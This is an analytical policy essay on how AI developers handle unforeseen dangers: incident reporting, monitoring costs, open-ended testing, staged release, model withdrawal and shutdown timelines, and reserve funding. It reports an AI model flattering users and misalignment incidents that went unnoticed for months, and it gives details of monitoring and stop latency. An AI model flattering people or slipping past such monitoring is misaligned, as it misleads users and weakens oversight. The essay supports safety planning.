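The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both dates are right, at least one incident went unnoticed for about five months. A company can report only the incidents it detects, and detection costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

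Legal reporting duties mostly cover harm that has already happened. Under the EU code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. Most of OpenAI's six incidents were closer to near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they offer a chance to learn earlier about a danger nobody has listed.

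### Open-ended testing

In open-ended testing, people explore a model without a fixed list of questions. The best evidence for it comes from OpenAI's release of a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. Before the release, some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no formal test for flattery, and its measurements and user trials looked good, so it released the update anyway. The testers had detected a problem that wasn't on the company's checklist, but nobody had decided how much an unexplained worry should count against good test scores.

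A tester can also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a trial of 10,000. Those seven cases would be hard to distinguish from illness that would have occurred anyway, and a trial lasting a few days would miss any effect that takes months.

### Staged release

Staged release gives a small group access first. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, for example, gave defenders a head start on criminals. It is less clear how well this works against unlisted dangers, because the first users are usually specialists, who are likely to find technical flaws but unlikely to reveal how lonely teenagers will use a chatbot. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for trouble or prepare for it. The delayed release of GPT-2 offers little evidence of a benefit, since the fear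 behind it proved to be a false alarm.

### The power to stop or withdraw a model

OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days of releasing it, before it fully understood the cause. Withdrawal works against any danger that people notice while the company still controls the model, but not after the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone can keep a copy.

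Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as people grow attached to it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale. GPT-4o had been available for only 15 months, and the users who depended on it most had the strongest reason to object.

For models still in training, OpenAI can stop research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But it could take up to an hour for that instruction to be given. Under the August rules, the company aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system's detecting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

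Companies may also be reluctant to stop when their rivals carry on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not provide adequate protections. Since February 2026, its commitments have depended partly on what competitors do. For example, it promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but planners should then be less confident that a company able to withdraw a model would do so.

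### Uncommitted money and staff

A reserve is money that a funder keeps until someone identifies a new danger. In the example, a unit spent on general-purpose measures works 40% as well against an unlisted danger as a unit spent on a specific measure would. A unit in reserve can buy the specific measure, but only if someone identifies the danger in time. Considering unlisted dangers alone, the reserve is therefore better if the chance of identifying the danger in time is above 40%. This favours a reserve for slow harms, such as dependence on chatbots, and general-purpose measures for sudden ones.

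Public health offers some evidence that reserves save time. After delays in funding its responses to earlier epidemics, the United States set up a rapid response fund for infectious diseases, which did not require officials to know which disease was coming. When Covid-19 appeared, they could draw on $105 million from the fund about a month before Congress passed an emergency budget of $8.3 billion. The fund was tiny compared with what the country eventually spent.

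Skilled staff are harder to keep in reserve, because a quiet year makes them look unnecessary. In its first framework, OpenAI gave research, testing and monitoring to a dedicated Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. A funder who pays for such a team could specify in advance how many people must stay free of work on product launches, and for how long.
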